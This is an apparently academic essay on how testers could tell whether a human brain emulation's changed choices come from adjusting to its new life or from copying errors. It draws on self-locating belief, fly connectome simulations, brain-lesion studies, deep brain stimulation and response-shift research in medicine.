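An emulation that might itself be a copy could treat copies well for purely selfish reasons. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when his enemies tell him they have made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, whose experiences are indistinguishable from his own. They will torture the duplicate if it doesn't surrender. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but he can't tell whether he is one, so he has a selfish reason to surrender.

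Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider it equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender. His memories of growing up as Dr. Evil don't help, because the duplicate has them too. This reasoning applies only when someone is sure that both people exist and that nothing in their experience tells them apart. It doesn't imply that everyone should give even odds to being a brain in a vat.

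To defend the equal odds, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. In one version, both men wake up however the coin lands. The toss doesn't affect who is who, so "Al and tails" is nine times as likely as "Al and heads". In another version, only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, so he should think "duplicate and tails" nine times as likely as "Al and heads". Elga argues that this ratio also holds when both men wake up. If so, "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" are equally likely, because each is nine times as likely as "Al and heads". Similar reasoning shows that the two heads cases are equally likely.

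Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind usually rest on confusing uncertainty (having no idea which person you are) with risk (knowing that the chances are even). Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares Elga's reasoning to a well-known mistake about a game show, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, sees the host open a losing door and wrongly thinks switching to the remaining door gives no advantage.

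If Elga is right, this kind of uncertainty can turn a certain payment into a gamble. Suppose two copies of Ana wake in identical rooms, each with 100 to spare. The testers tell both that if they agree to a deal, copy A will gain 200 and copy B will lose 100. A copy that knew it was A would agree. A copy that thought it was equally likely to be A or B would face the bet that Ana refused, and with her utility function it would refuse too. It would agree if both copies could first commit to splitting the result equally, because each would then be certain to gain 50.

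Knowing about copies could also make an emulation look extremely impatient. If the company announced that it was running 100 indistinguishable copies and would delete 99 of them tonight, each copy would have a 1% chance of receiving a payment due next year. Even with no other reason to discount the future, each would want 10,000 next year in place of 100 today.

Testers can prevent most of this by telling each emulation which one it is and giving it a room of its own. They should take the same care with Ana's baseline session. If she knew that they would later put her emulation through an exact replay of it, she might wonder during the session whether she was already the emulation. By Elga's principle, one planned replay would make it equally likely that she was the original or the emulation. She might then answer questions about next year's money differently than if she took her own future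 for granted.

Elga is uneasy about where his principle leads. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains with experiences identical to his, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. His enemies could respond with thousands of their own, and he with millions. A company running emulations could use the same method on Ana, making many copies of her and threatening to delete any that refused its terms. A copy might have exactly Ana's values and give in only because it feared that the threat applied to it.

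### Predictions about groups of copies

Some writers expect copies to cooperate far more closely than twins do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, predicts that competition will favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thinks such groups could help solve global coordination problems but also increase the risk that human values are overridden. In Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala's summary of the argument on the website LessWrong, the groups' advantages come mostly from how easily their owners could duplicate emulations and preserve those with useful traits.

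The economist Robin Hanson, who has forecast an economy dominated by emulations, replied at length in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias. He presents Shulman's paper as another argument that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, a view he attributes to the institute that posted the paper. All of this is speculation about what competition would reward.

Similarity between copies is not enough to support Shulman's prediction. A causal decision theorist might defect against her own copy. An emulation that would give its copy six coins might refuse to die for it, and Parfit's argument gives it no special reason to, because its own future would end and the copy's would not continue it. Copies with the same blind spots could also fail together, for example by losing all the group's money on one bad investment, which would leave the group less able to compete.

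Selection could still produce self-sacrificing groups from people who were not at all self-sacrificing. Suppose the company branches Ana's emulation every month, and ordinary experience moves each branch's gift to a stranger up or down by as much as one coin. If the company deletes all but the most generous branch each time, the gift could rise from three coins to ten in seven months. Ana herself might have undergone any one month's change, but the company's selection would have caused the total change, so testers should count it as tampering. They could detect it only if the company had kept a record of the deleted branches.

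## What would copying errors do to the same choices?

So far, the emulation's choices have changed because an accurate copy of Ana met a new situation, or because the company interfered with it. Copying errors could change the same choices. In the earlier equation, their effect is E(new) − O(new), the difference between what the emulation does and what Ana would have done in its place.

Errors can enter when technicians image the brain, when modellers fill in what the images don't show, and when a computer runs the resulting model. The best evidence about the effects of these errors comes from fly models with known faults and from people with brain injuries.

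### How a mistake in the model reaches a choice

Tracing software can miss synapses. Linssen and Koene cite a map of a fly larva's brain in which manual proofreading suggested that some were missing. Many neuroscientists think the brain stores memories in its synapses, so enough omissions could erase or distort memories. If Ana's emulation had lost the memory of a friend who never repaid a loan, it might lend money more readily than she did, even though its values were the same.

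Other faults come from things the images don't show directly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a model of 172,433 fly neurons in a simulated body without tuning any of its settings. Software predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, but it was wrong about one pair of cells, so they excited the fly's centre for learning about smells instead of inhibiting it. Some connections in the model's smell pathway were also far too strong. An odour activated 68% of the learning centre's main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and nearly as many kept firing when there was no odour.

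An obvious test of behaviour would have missed this. The team trained 20 virtual flies by pairing an odour with a signal that stood for punishment, and afterwards none of them approached the odour, much as real flies learn to avoid it. But when the team gave 20 flies the signal without the odour, none of them approached it either, even though nothing had linked it to the punishment. After the team cut the overactive connections to 15% of their strength, all 20 flies punished without the odour approached it, and none of those punished with it did.

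In the uncorrected model, punishment weakened the response to an unrelated odour as much as the response to the punished one. An emulation with a similar fault might become wary of all bets after losing one, whereas Ana would have avoided only that bet.

Missing background activity can even reverse an action. When Minnick and colleagues stimulated a steering neuron in an otherwise silent network, the fly turned away from the neuron's side, but it turned toward that side when the smell receptors were also active. The chemicals that adjust a brain's activity from moment to moment may matter in a similar way, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still leave them out. Linssen and Koene mention a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, one of these chemicals, at the front of the brain. Researchers have associated a common variant of the gene with better working memory, so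 an emulation with the wrong dopamine settings might keep fewer things in mind as it compared its options.

An emulation might also lack plasticity, the ability of synapses to change with experience. It could match Ana's baseline on the first day and for years afterward, because it couldn't learn anything that would change its answers. For example, it would never become more patient, no matter how long its operator proved reliable.

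The computer can add errors of its own. It recalculates the state of the brain at fixed intervals, and if the intervals are too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different times fire together. Linssen and Koene say this false synchrony fades as the intervals get shorter, but halving the interval typically doubles the computation, so a company has a financial reason to keep the intervals long. Nobody knows how false synchrony would affect a person's choices.

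### Errors that make choices less consistent

A brain may tolerate many copying errors if they are scattered at random. Minnick and colleagues put three odour sources behind a wall, and the intact fly reached all three. With a random 20% of its neurons removed, it still reached 2.5 on average. When the team removed only the learning centre, the fly reached none, but it walked almost as well as before, so a tester who watched it walk would have had no reason to suspect that it had stopped seeking food smells.

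In people, the best-studied damage is to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region mentioned earlier in connection with gut feelings. Several studies found that people with damage there choose in circles more often than other people, taking A over B, B over C and then C over A. They may have no stable ranking of the options, or they may have one but change their minds more often.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested 13 people with ventromedial frontal damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles. Some pairs came up 15 times, which let the team distinguish a circular preference (A over B, B over C, but C over A) from a change of mind. None of the 13 showed significant evidence of circular preferences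 in any category, but their choices varied more. On pairs that came up only once, they chose in circles 9.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for healthy people.

Even slight inconsistency can produce these circles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and picks the preferred option 95% of the time. If the slips are independent, about 4.8% of such sets of three choices will form a circle. If the person picks the preferred option only 90% of the time, 9% will.

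The evidence for this pattern is modest. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of research on ventromedial damage, reports that the effects are small and do not always appear. In Yu and colleagues' study, people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe made circular choices almost as often (9.1%) as those with ventromedial damage, so testers couldn't use the pattern to identify which part of an emulation was faulty.

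Repeating a test should expose noise, because a noisy emulation would take Ana's bet on some days and refuse it on others. But noise can look like a shift if the original nearly always gave the same answer. If Ana refused the bet 19 times out of 20, random mistakes would mostly turn refusals into acceptances, so her emulation would take the bet more often than she did.

### Errors that push choices in one direction

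Other damage moves choices in a consistent direction. In the card game described earlier, people with ventromedial damage kept drawing from the losing decks. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* describes three explanations that researchers considered: the patients might be too drawn to rewards, too little bothered by losses, or insensitive to later consequences of any kind. In a new version of the game, the losses came immediately and the rewards came later. The patients still preferred the bad decks, which fits the third explanation. A similar error in Ana's emulation should have raised its discount rate, but the testers found that it had fallen.

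Damage can also change how people treat others. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* compared 25 people with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants chose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. Those with ventromedial damage put in less effort for the other person than either comparison group. Damage toward the middle of the brain made people less helpful, but damage further to the side made them more helpful than patients whose injuries were elsewhere.

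*Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* also reports that some medial frontal damage raised people's sensitivity to reward and some lowered it. So even if testers knew which region an error affected, they might not be able to predict whether Ana's emulation would give its copy more coins or fewer.

Injured patients show what kinds of change are possible, but they are a poor guide to how likely each change is in an emulation. Unlike an injury, which destroys tissue in one place, a modelling error might leave every neuron where it belongs but give a million of them slightly wrong settings.

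### Errors that look like good reasoning

The hardest error to recognise would be one that made the emulation's choices look more sensible than Ana's. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one person with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet money on the outcome. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, although this didn't help them. People with the damage showed less bias and made more rational decisions.

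Dementia can have a similar effect on choices in the Allais paradox. Many people would take a certain million over a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. But when offered an 11% chance of one million or a 10% chance of five million, many of the same people take the second. No utility function for money fits both choices. One explanation is that people anticipate how much they would regret ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million.

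*Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* reports that people with this disease, which damages the front of the brain, don't show the usual inconsistency in choices between gambles. The paper suggests that they may have trouble imagining how they would feel if a risky choice went badly. They look more rational than healthy people on this measure, but probably because they have lost an ability. In another task they took risks.

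Ana's emulation accepted a bet that would gain it 50 on average. If an error had removed its ability to anticipate regret, it could still correctly defend the choice by pointing to the average gain. Asking for its reasons therefore wouldn't show whether a copying error caused the choice, because it could give the same good argument either way.

Such an error needn't make the emulation's choices inconsistent. Ana's utility is the square root of her spare money, or that amount raised to the power 0.5. If one wrong setting changed the exponent to 0.65, the emulation would accept the bet even with only 100 to spare. It would apply the same new function to every other bet, so it would pass any test for circular preferences.

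There is no evidence that copying errors would often change choices this consistently. But many choices depend on the same few quantities, such as how much a loss hurts, and an error in one of them would change all the choices that depend on it. So testers can't conclude that an emulation is accurate just because its new choices are consistent with each other.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

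An emulation could also match the original's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its brain model. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network, the decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs, and rewarded it for imitating real flies.

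The result walked much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't have encoded how to walk. Brunton and colleagues say the decoder did all the learning and that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well.

*The digital sphinx* didn't test that last claim, and the journal's reviewers asked the team to replace the worm's wiring with a shuffled or random network. One reviewer also doubted that the model was meaningless, since worms and walking flies both rely on rhythmic activity. The same reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that a model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way on purpose. Ana's testers would have the same problem, because they would be looking for errors they hadn't introduced on purpose.

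A human emulation would also need software to turn brain activity into speech and movement. If the company trained this software on recordings of Ana, it might reproduce her accent, jokes and usual answers even if the brain model were badly wrong. The company should therefore say which parts of the system it trained, and on what data.

### The dispute over an uploaded fly

Brunton and colleagues were responding to a claim made in March 2026 by Michael Andregg, the head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) explains that the company used the fly brain model published by Shiu and colleagues to control a simulated body, and gives its "behavior accuracy" as 91%. That figure appears to be the share of experimental predictions the brain model got right, not how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matched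 a real fly's. Andregg acknowledges that the company couldn't trace the motor neurons to the body, because nobody had scanned it, and that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* rejects the claim, arguing that the body model came with routines for walking and grooming and that the brain model only switched them on. With such a body, even random signals could produce movement that looks like a fly's. The foundation, to which Linssen and Koene belong, wants emulation to succeed, so it has no obvious motive to dismiss good work. The neurons that light up in the company's video belong to a separate model of the fly's visual system, described in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. That model was trained to perform a task and does not represent any particular fly.

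The foundation is right that the video doesn't show an upload, but its criticism doesn't prove that wiring is unimportant. Minnick and colleagues linked their brain model to a body using fixed rules and no trained decoder. The fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources. When they scrambled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18% of them. The body still supplied the walking and a hand-written rule did the steering, so neither is evidence for the brain model. The wiring determined how strongly the odour attracted the fly, and scrambling it removed most of that attraction.

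How much a match proves depends on how often a faulty copy would match too. Suppose 95% of accurate copies and 90% of faulty ones would pass a test of walking and talking like Ana. If a tester initially thought there was a 50% chance that the copy was accurate, a pass would raise that to only 51%.

### Different settings, same activity

Looking inside the brain model helps, but it can still miss a copying error. Suppose a neuron's response is the strength of its synapse multiplied by the cell's sensitivity. In Ana's brain, the strength is 3 and the sensitivity is 2. The modellers swap the two values by mistake, but the response is still 6, so no test under calm conditions could reveal the error. If stress then adds 2 to the sensitivity, Ana's neuron responds at 12 and the emulation's at 10.

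Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, and it is common in models of real circuits. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a small lobster circuit that produces a regular rhythm. They tried 20,250,000 combinations of synapse strengths and cell types and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. Of these combinations, 452,516 fell within the range of the real animals on all 15 features measured. Some produced almost the same rhythm even though the settings the team compared differed at least threefold. The team suggests that testing the circuits under different neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave, could rule some of them out.

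*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports the effects of changing the settings of 100 such models. The rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. If that holds for larger brains, it is a problem for emulation, because a connectome doesn't record those properties.

A complete wiring diagram would narrow the possibilities, but often not enough. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, one network stands in for a real brain, and a second network with the same wiring but different cell and synapse properties learns to reproduce its activity. The wiring alone often doesn't determine the activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the paper's theory can show which neurons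 are most useful to record.

That is encouraging for flies and fish, but in people even a small share of the neurons is far more than surgeons can record. Zanichelli and colleagues add that watching neural activity is often not enough to determine a model's settings, and that researchers also need to stimulate or silence neurons and observe the effects.

### When the unchanged answer is the error

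Choices can be ambiguous in the same way as circuits. Ana discounts money steeply, but suppose she is much more patient about a grove she has planted, which only she will enjoy. She discounts that enjoyment at 2% a year, and her risk of dying adds another 2%. If the full-grown grove would be worth 100 to her in forty years, it is worth about 20 to her today.

The modellers don't know how Ana's brain combines patience with the risk of death, so they give the emulation a single discount rate and adjust it until its answers match her baseline. The resulting rate is 4%. This emulation also values the grove at 20, but it ignores its chances of survival. Suppose this emulation and an accurate copy then both learn that they face no risk of ending in the next forty years.

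| Who is choosing | Yearly risk of ending | Value now of 100 in forty years |
|---|---|---|
| Ana before the scan | 2% | 20 |
| Accurate emulation | None | 45 |
| Faulty emulation | None | 20 |

Testers who looked only for a match with the baseline would pass the faulty emulation and fail the accurate one. The new situation should have raised the faulty emulation's answer by 25, but the copying error lowered it by the same amount, leaving it at the baseline.

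Asking Ana about more delays before the scan wouldn't have helped, because a rate of 4% gives the same answers as 2% plus 2% at every delay, as long as the risk of death stays at 2%. Both give 67 for ten years, 45 for twenty and 20 for forty. The modellers adjusted the rate to produce this match, so it isn't evidence of accuracy.

An accurate emulation could still say 20 if it doubted the promise of forty safe years or answered out of habit, so testers would need to ask what it expects before they attribute an unchanged answer to a copying error.

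The same fault would show up if the emulation's prospects got worse. If the company announced a 10% yearly risk of closing and deleting everything, an accurate copy that believed the announcement would value the grove at less than 1, while the faulty copy would still value it at 20.

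## How has medicine told adjustment to a new life from damage by the treatment?

Doctors face much the same problem as Ana's testers when a treatment changes both a patient's brain and the life the patient goes back to. If the patient then behaves differently, the treatment may have done harm, or the patient may be responding to sudden good health. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations after epilepsy surgery and electrical brain stimulation. Others have studied patients whose answers to a questionnaire change because they now understand the questions differently.

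### Getting well after epilepsy surgery

When drugs don't stop a person's epileptic seizures, surgeons can sometimes stop them by removing the front part of one temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. In the early 1990s, the Australian epilepsy specialist Peter Bladin drove around the country to see how his patients were doing after this operation. In *The other side of seizure freedom*, an interview from the International League Against Epilepsy, his colleague Sarah Wilson recalls that most of the patients were free of seizures, but many were struggling, and some had considered suicide. They said people now expected things of them that they didn't know how to deal with. Some missed their epilepsy and called it an old friend.

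Bladin named this the "burden of normality". Wilson, Bladin and Saling (2001), in *The "burden of normality"*, describe how patients must give up the roles that came with a long illness and learn to be well. *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery* adds that other people become less considerate as they expect more of the patient, and that a relationship may suffer if it relied on one partner needing the other.

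That first paper was theoretical. It classified the symptoms but couldn't show that adjustment had caused them, because every patient had also lost a piece of brain. A companion study, *The longitudinal course of adjustment after seizure surgery* (Wilson, Bladin and colleagues, 2001), followed 90 patients for two years after the operation, and 66% reported symptoms at some point. If the missing tissue had caused the symptoms, patients who still had seizures should have reported them about as often as patients who had none, since surgeons had operated on the same part of the brain in both groups. But at the two-year review, patients whose seizures had stopped were significantly more likely to report symptoms than those who still had seizures.

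The comparison has weaknesses. The patients whose seizures stopped were not a random group, and surgeons may have removed more tissue, or different tissue, from them. The end of seizures is also a physical change in the brain. And interviewers who ask about the difficulties of being well may find less to record in someone who is still ill.

Studies of other illnesses partly separate adjustment from damage. In *Psychosocial adjustment following relief of chronic narcolepsy*, Wilson, Frazer and colleagues (2007) studied people whose sudden sleep attacks had responded to medication. According to ILAE, they too reported features of the burden of normality, although they had lost no brain tissue. The drugs still acted on their brains, so Wilson's student Natalie Genardini studied people who had lived with a heart condition from birth until a procedure suddenly corrected it. She found the same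 features in them.

Together, these studies show that getting well can be enough to cause this kind of trouble, because a missing piece of temporal lobe can't explain what happened to the heart patients. But any particular epilepsy patient might be adjusting to good health and suffering from the loss of tissue at the same time, so the studies don't show that getting well was the cause in that patient's case.

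Later research on epilepsy is less consistent. Tanrıverdi (2008), in *Psychosocial Outcome After Extratemporal Epilepsy Surgery*, cites some studies in which patients did well socially and emotionally only if their seizures stopped completely, and others in which patients improved even when they didn't. *Suicidality in Patients With Epilepsy* reports that psychiatric disorders appeared, returned or got worse in 18 to 46% of patients after surgery. If the burden of normality caused most of the suicidal thinking, the risk should be higher among patients whose seizures had stopped, but the evidence for this is mixed.

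A British study suggests that a patient's character before surgery affects how they adjust. *Predicting the psychosocial outcome of epilepsy surgery* (2016) found that patients who were more anxious beforehand had a worse quality of life afterwards, and those who tended to make the best of a situation had a better one. If emulations are similar, testers could use Ana's baseline to predict how hard she would find her new life. The evidence is thin, though, because the study enrolled 77 patients and had follow-up data for at most 34.

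### Turning the stimulator off

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. This can relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, but some patients' personalities seem to change. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* assessed 40 patients before surgery and again after three months of stimulation. The patients rated themselves as less persistent than before, and their relatives said they were more likely to act without thinking ahead. But the patients could also move better and were taking less of their dopamine medication, which can itself affect impulsiveness. Any of these changes might have altered their behaviour.

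Gilbert (2012) argued in *The burden of normality* that discussions of deep brain stimulation had given too little attention to the difficulty of becoming well. According to the International League Against Epilepsy, a 2019 review of more than 80 Parkinson's studies found strong support for that idea.

*Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality, identity or the sense of self. A reply, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018), describes as its most striking result that only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link. The eight primary studies of the question all lacked a control group, so relief from the illness could have caused the changes, or uncovered psychiatric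 problems that the other symptoms had hidden. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) also points to a lack of randomised trials.

Doctors who use DBS can turn it off and see what happens, unlike surgeons who remove tissue. Pugh and colleagues work out what three possible results would mean. The last row of the table adds a fourth, in which the change continues after the stimulation stops.

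| Symptoms with the stimulator on | Personality with it on | Personality with it off | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better | Changed | As before surgery | Stimulation changes personality directly |
| Better | As before surgery | As before surgery | Relief alone need not change personality |
| Better | Changed | As before surgery | Stimulation or relief could be the cause |
| Better | Changed | Still changed | Something lasting has happened, such as learning or damage from the surgery |

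The third result is the awkward one, and Pugh and colleagues say that personality changes often accompany relief of symptoms. Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease is reckless when his stimulator is on. When it is off, he is cautious and his tremor returns. The current may act directly on whatever makes him cautious, or he may take more risks because he can finally drive and go out. The reversal shows that his recklessness depends on the stimulator, but it can't show which explanation is right because both predict it.

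Pugh and colleagues say that separating them would require a control group whose illness had improved just as much, from the same starting point, without stimulation. That group would correspond to O(new) in the earlier equation, because it would show the effect of the new circumstances without the intervention. Few such people exist, because DBS is usually tried only after other treatments have failed.

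Researchers can learn a little more by adjusting the current, which newer electrodes let doctors steer toward or away from neighbouring tissue. If a patient's personality changes with the direction of the current while the relief stays the same, Pugh and colleagues would suspect that the current is reaching tissue the surgeons didn't mean to stimulate. That result would also be evidence against relief as the cause of the personality change.

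A test with the stimulator off can miss anything the patient has learned. After a year of taking risks, the man in the example may have come to enjoy casinos, lost his savings and fallen out with his wife. Turning off the current won't undo any of that, so the lack of a reversal doesn't prove that the stimulation was harmless. A short test can also mislead in the other direction. If months of easy walking have made him confident, he will probably still be confident after an afternoon with the stimulator off, even though his confidence came from the relief of his symptoms.

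Pugh and colleagues doubt that the cause of a disturbing personality change matters much, because the change is a clinical problem regardless. That is sensible advice for a doctor, but Ana's testers need to know the cause to say whether the company made a bad copy.

### When patients read the question differently

Patients may also give a different answer because they have changed how they judge themselves. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* traces this idea to education research in the 1970s. G. S. Howard and colleagues pointed out that people's self-ratings before and after a course are comparable only if they use the same standard both times. A student might rate her writing at 7 out of 10, discover on the course how much she had been getting wrong, and rate it at 6 afterwards even though it had improved.

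Health researchers call this "response shift". According to *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, most of them use Sprangers and Schwartz's 1999 definition, which covers three kinds of change. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Have the patient's values changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The patient's internal scale | After meeting sicker people, she rates the same pain at 4, where she used to say 7 | No |
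| Reprioritisation | How much each part of life counts | Friends now matter more than work to her overall rating | Possibly |
| Reconceptualisation | What the question means to her | "Good health" used to mean running, and now means living at home | Not necessarily |

*Response shifting*, which combines the results of 14 studies based largely on what patients said in their own words, found evidence of all three. For example, patients recalibrated when they compared themselves with people in poorer health, and reprioritised when the effects of treatment forced them to change their goals.

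Researchers testing whether a drug works usually try to detect response shift and adjust for it. Ana's family might care about response shift more than anything else, because a change in priorities can be a change in values. Adjusting for it could remove the information they wanted.

The simplest way to look for recalibration is the "then-test". Suppose a patient rates her energy at 60 out of 100 before treatment and 65 three months later. The researcher then asks her to rate her pre-treatment energy again, using her current standard, and she says 40.

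- Raw change: 65 − 60 = 5
- Change measured by her new standard: 65 − 40 = 25
- Recalibration: 40 − 60 = −20

The raw change is the sum of the other two. By her present standard, the treatment helped a great deal. The two original ratings show little of that benefit because she now expects more of a good day.

All this assumes that she remembers her earlier state correctly. If she would have said 50 with an accurate memory, her standard has shifted by only 10 points, the other 10 points come from faulty memory, and her real gain is 15. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, acknowledges that no valid method exists for separating errors of memory from recalibration. The study counted a shift as meaningful only if it reached 10 points out of 100. This patient's apparent shift of 20 points would qualify, even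 though half of it comes from misremembering.

Frans Oort published a method in 2005 that doesn't depend on memory. It uses structural equation modelling, a family of statistical techniques for estimating something that nobody can measure directly from several things that they can. The model assumes that a hidden quantity, such as physical health, lies behind a patient's answers to several questions:

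answer = intercept + loading × hidden health + error

The loading is how strongly the answer depends on health, and the intercept is the part that does not depend on health. *Detecting response shift in health-related quality of life measurement* applies the method to people with high blood pressure in four steps. The researchers first fit the model to the answers from before and after treatment, letting the intercepts and loadings differ between the two. They then fit a version in which the intercepts and loadings stay the same. If the second version fits clearly worse, they look for the questions responsible. Finally, they allow for those differences and estimate how much health itself has changed.

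According to *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, a change in an intercept indicates recalibration, and a change in the size of a loading indicates reprioritisation. If answers to a question start or stop depending on one of the hidden quantities, that indicates reconceptualisation.

Suppose four questions all have a loading of 1, and a higher score always means better health. After treatment, the average answer rises by 10 points on three of them and falls by 5 on the fourth, which is about pain. The model can fit this as a 10-point rise in health and a 15-point fall in the intercept of the pain question, because the other three answers all rose by 10. If health had risen by 10 but patients had become 15 points stricter on all four questions, every answer would have fallen by 5, and the model would have shown a decline in health.

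The method also assumes that the hidden quantity causes the answers. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* (Testa, Di Cuonzo and colleagues, 2021) addresses cases where this assumption is wrong. For instance, losing a job might lower someone's quality of life rather than result from it.

A control group helps show whether the treatment caused a change. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* describes models that include both treated and untreated patients from three randomised trials. If both groups shifted equally, the therapy would probably not be the cause.

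### What carries over to emulations

Recalibration should be less of a problem for Ana's tests than for a questionnaire about health, because she can choose between 100 now and 130 next year without rating a feeling on a private scale. Testers who rely on questions that do require such a rating, such as how much a loss would hurt, will have the same trouble as doctors.

Changes in meaning could affect even the coin test. After a year among other emulations, Ana's emulation might take "a stranger" to mean another emulation, while Ana had pictured a biological human. Both would then have given three coins, but to different kinds of recipient. The testers can avoid this by saying exactly who gets the money.

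The then-test is riskier with an emulation than with a patient, because the emulation could judge Ana's old state only from copied memories, and an error in copying those memories would look like a change of standard. Oort's method needs answers from many people, and a hundred copies of Ana wouldn't do, since they would all share any mistakes in the scan. The method could at least handle her yes-or-no bet, because *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2015) extends it to answers in a few fixed categories.

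The most useful idea to borrow is Wilson and colleagues' comparison between patients who had the same operation but different lives afterwards. If a company emulated many people by one method, testers could check whether choices changed most among those whose circumstances changed most, a pattern that would point to adjustment. The comparison would have the same weakness here, because a badly copied person might lose their job or friends as a result of the errors, and testers could then wrongly blame those losses for the changed choices.

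Other parts of the medical approach have no equivalent for emulations. A surgeon removes a known piece of tissue and leaves the rest of the brain in place, so the operation could have damaged only a limited number of things. Technicians would have to reconstruct every part of an emulation's brain, and any part could be wrong. Its body, life expectancy and running speed might also change on the same day. Testers could restore some of its old conditions, but they couldn't undo the copying and return it to Ana's biological brain. They would also have no comparison group. Patients who recover equally well without DBS are hard to find, but it would be impossible to find someone who lives an emulation's life without being one.

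Testers could not rule out adjustment by testing an emulation immediately, because it might already be adjusting when it answered its first question. Epilepsy patients often developed symptoms within three months of surgery, and many still had them in the second year, but Wilson says some patients felt transformed from the moment they woke up.

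## Which experiments could separate an emulation's adjustment from a copying error?

Unlike doctors, Ana's testers could save the emulation's state at the moment it first runs and restart from it as often as they liked, changing the emulation's surroundings or what it knows. No experiment can measure O(new), the score Ana herself would have got in the emulation's circumstances, but six kinds of experiment could narrow down what it might have been.

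To see how these experiments would work, suppose Ana's discount rate averaged 30% across her baseline sessions, with a standard deviation of 3 points between sessions. Her emulation, which knows it is an emulation and lives in its new circumstances, averages 15% with the same standard deviation.

### Testing straight away

Linssen and Koene want the first tests directly after the upload, "under appropriately defined conditions". They expect these tests to show mainly the effects of the new hardware and software, because the person's view of themselves won't have had time to shift. They don't define the conditions, but for the money test, the testers would at least have to fix the emulation's running speed, bodily signals and income, and what they have told it.

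An immediate test can rule out values acquired through later experience. An emulation that gives 15% in its first hour can't have learned patience from a year with a reliable operator. If it gave 28% in its first hour and 15% a year later, experience would be a more likely cause, although a fault that built up slowly could produce the same pattern.

But the test can't rule out that the emulation is reacting to the news of what it is. In *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe how people think about little else, and feel strongly, when something important happens to them that they don't yet understand. The feeling fades once they find an explanation. An emulation that has just heard the news would be at the start of that process, so its first answers might be its least typical. The testers should hold one session before they break the news and another after.

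The testers could also use the first hour to look for faults in the software. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing an emulation with surrogate models, which are versions of it with different technical settings. Suppose the testers start a version that recalculates the brain's state twice as often, and its discount rate is 22% instead of 15%. Both versions are in the same situation, so the longer interval between calculations in the first must have caused some of the fall. If both versions gave 15%, the interval would probably not be the cause, but errors in the scan still could be, because both versions would share them.

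### Hiding the news

The testers could measure how the emulation chooses in Ana's old situation by rebuilding the room where she took her baseline tests, simulating a body that works like hers and not mentioning the scan. Ana's baseline score, O(old), comes from the same situation, so a large gap between it and the emulation's score, E(old), would point to a copying error.

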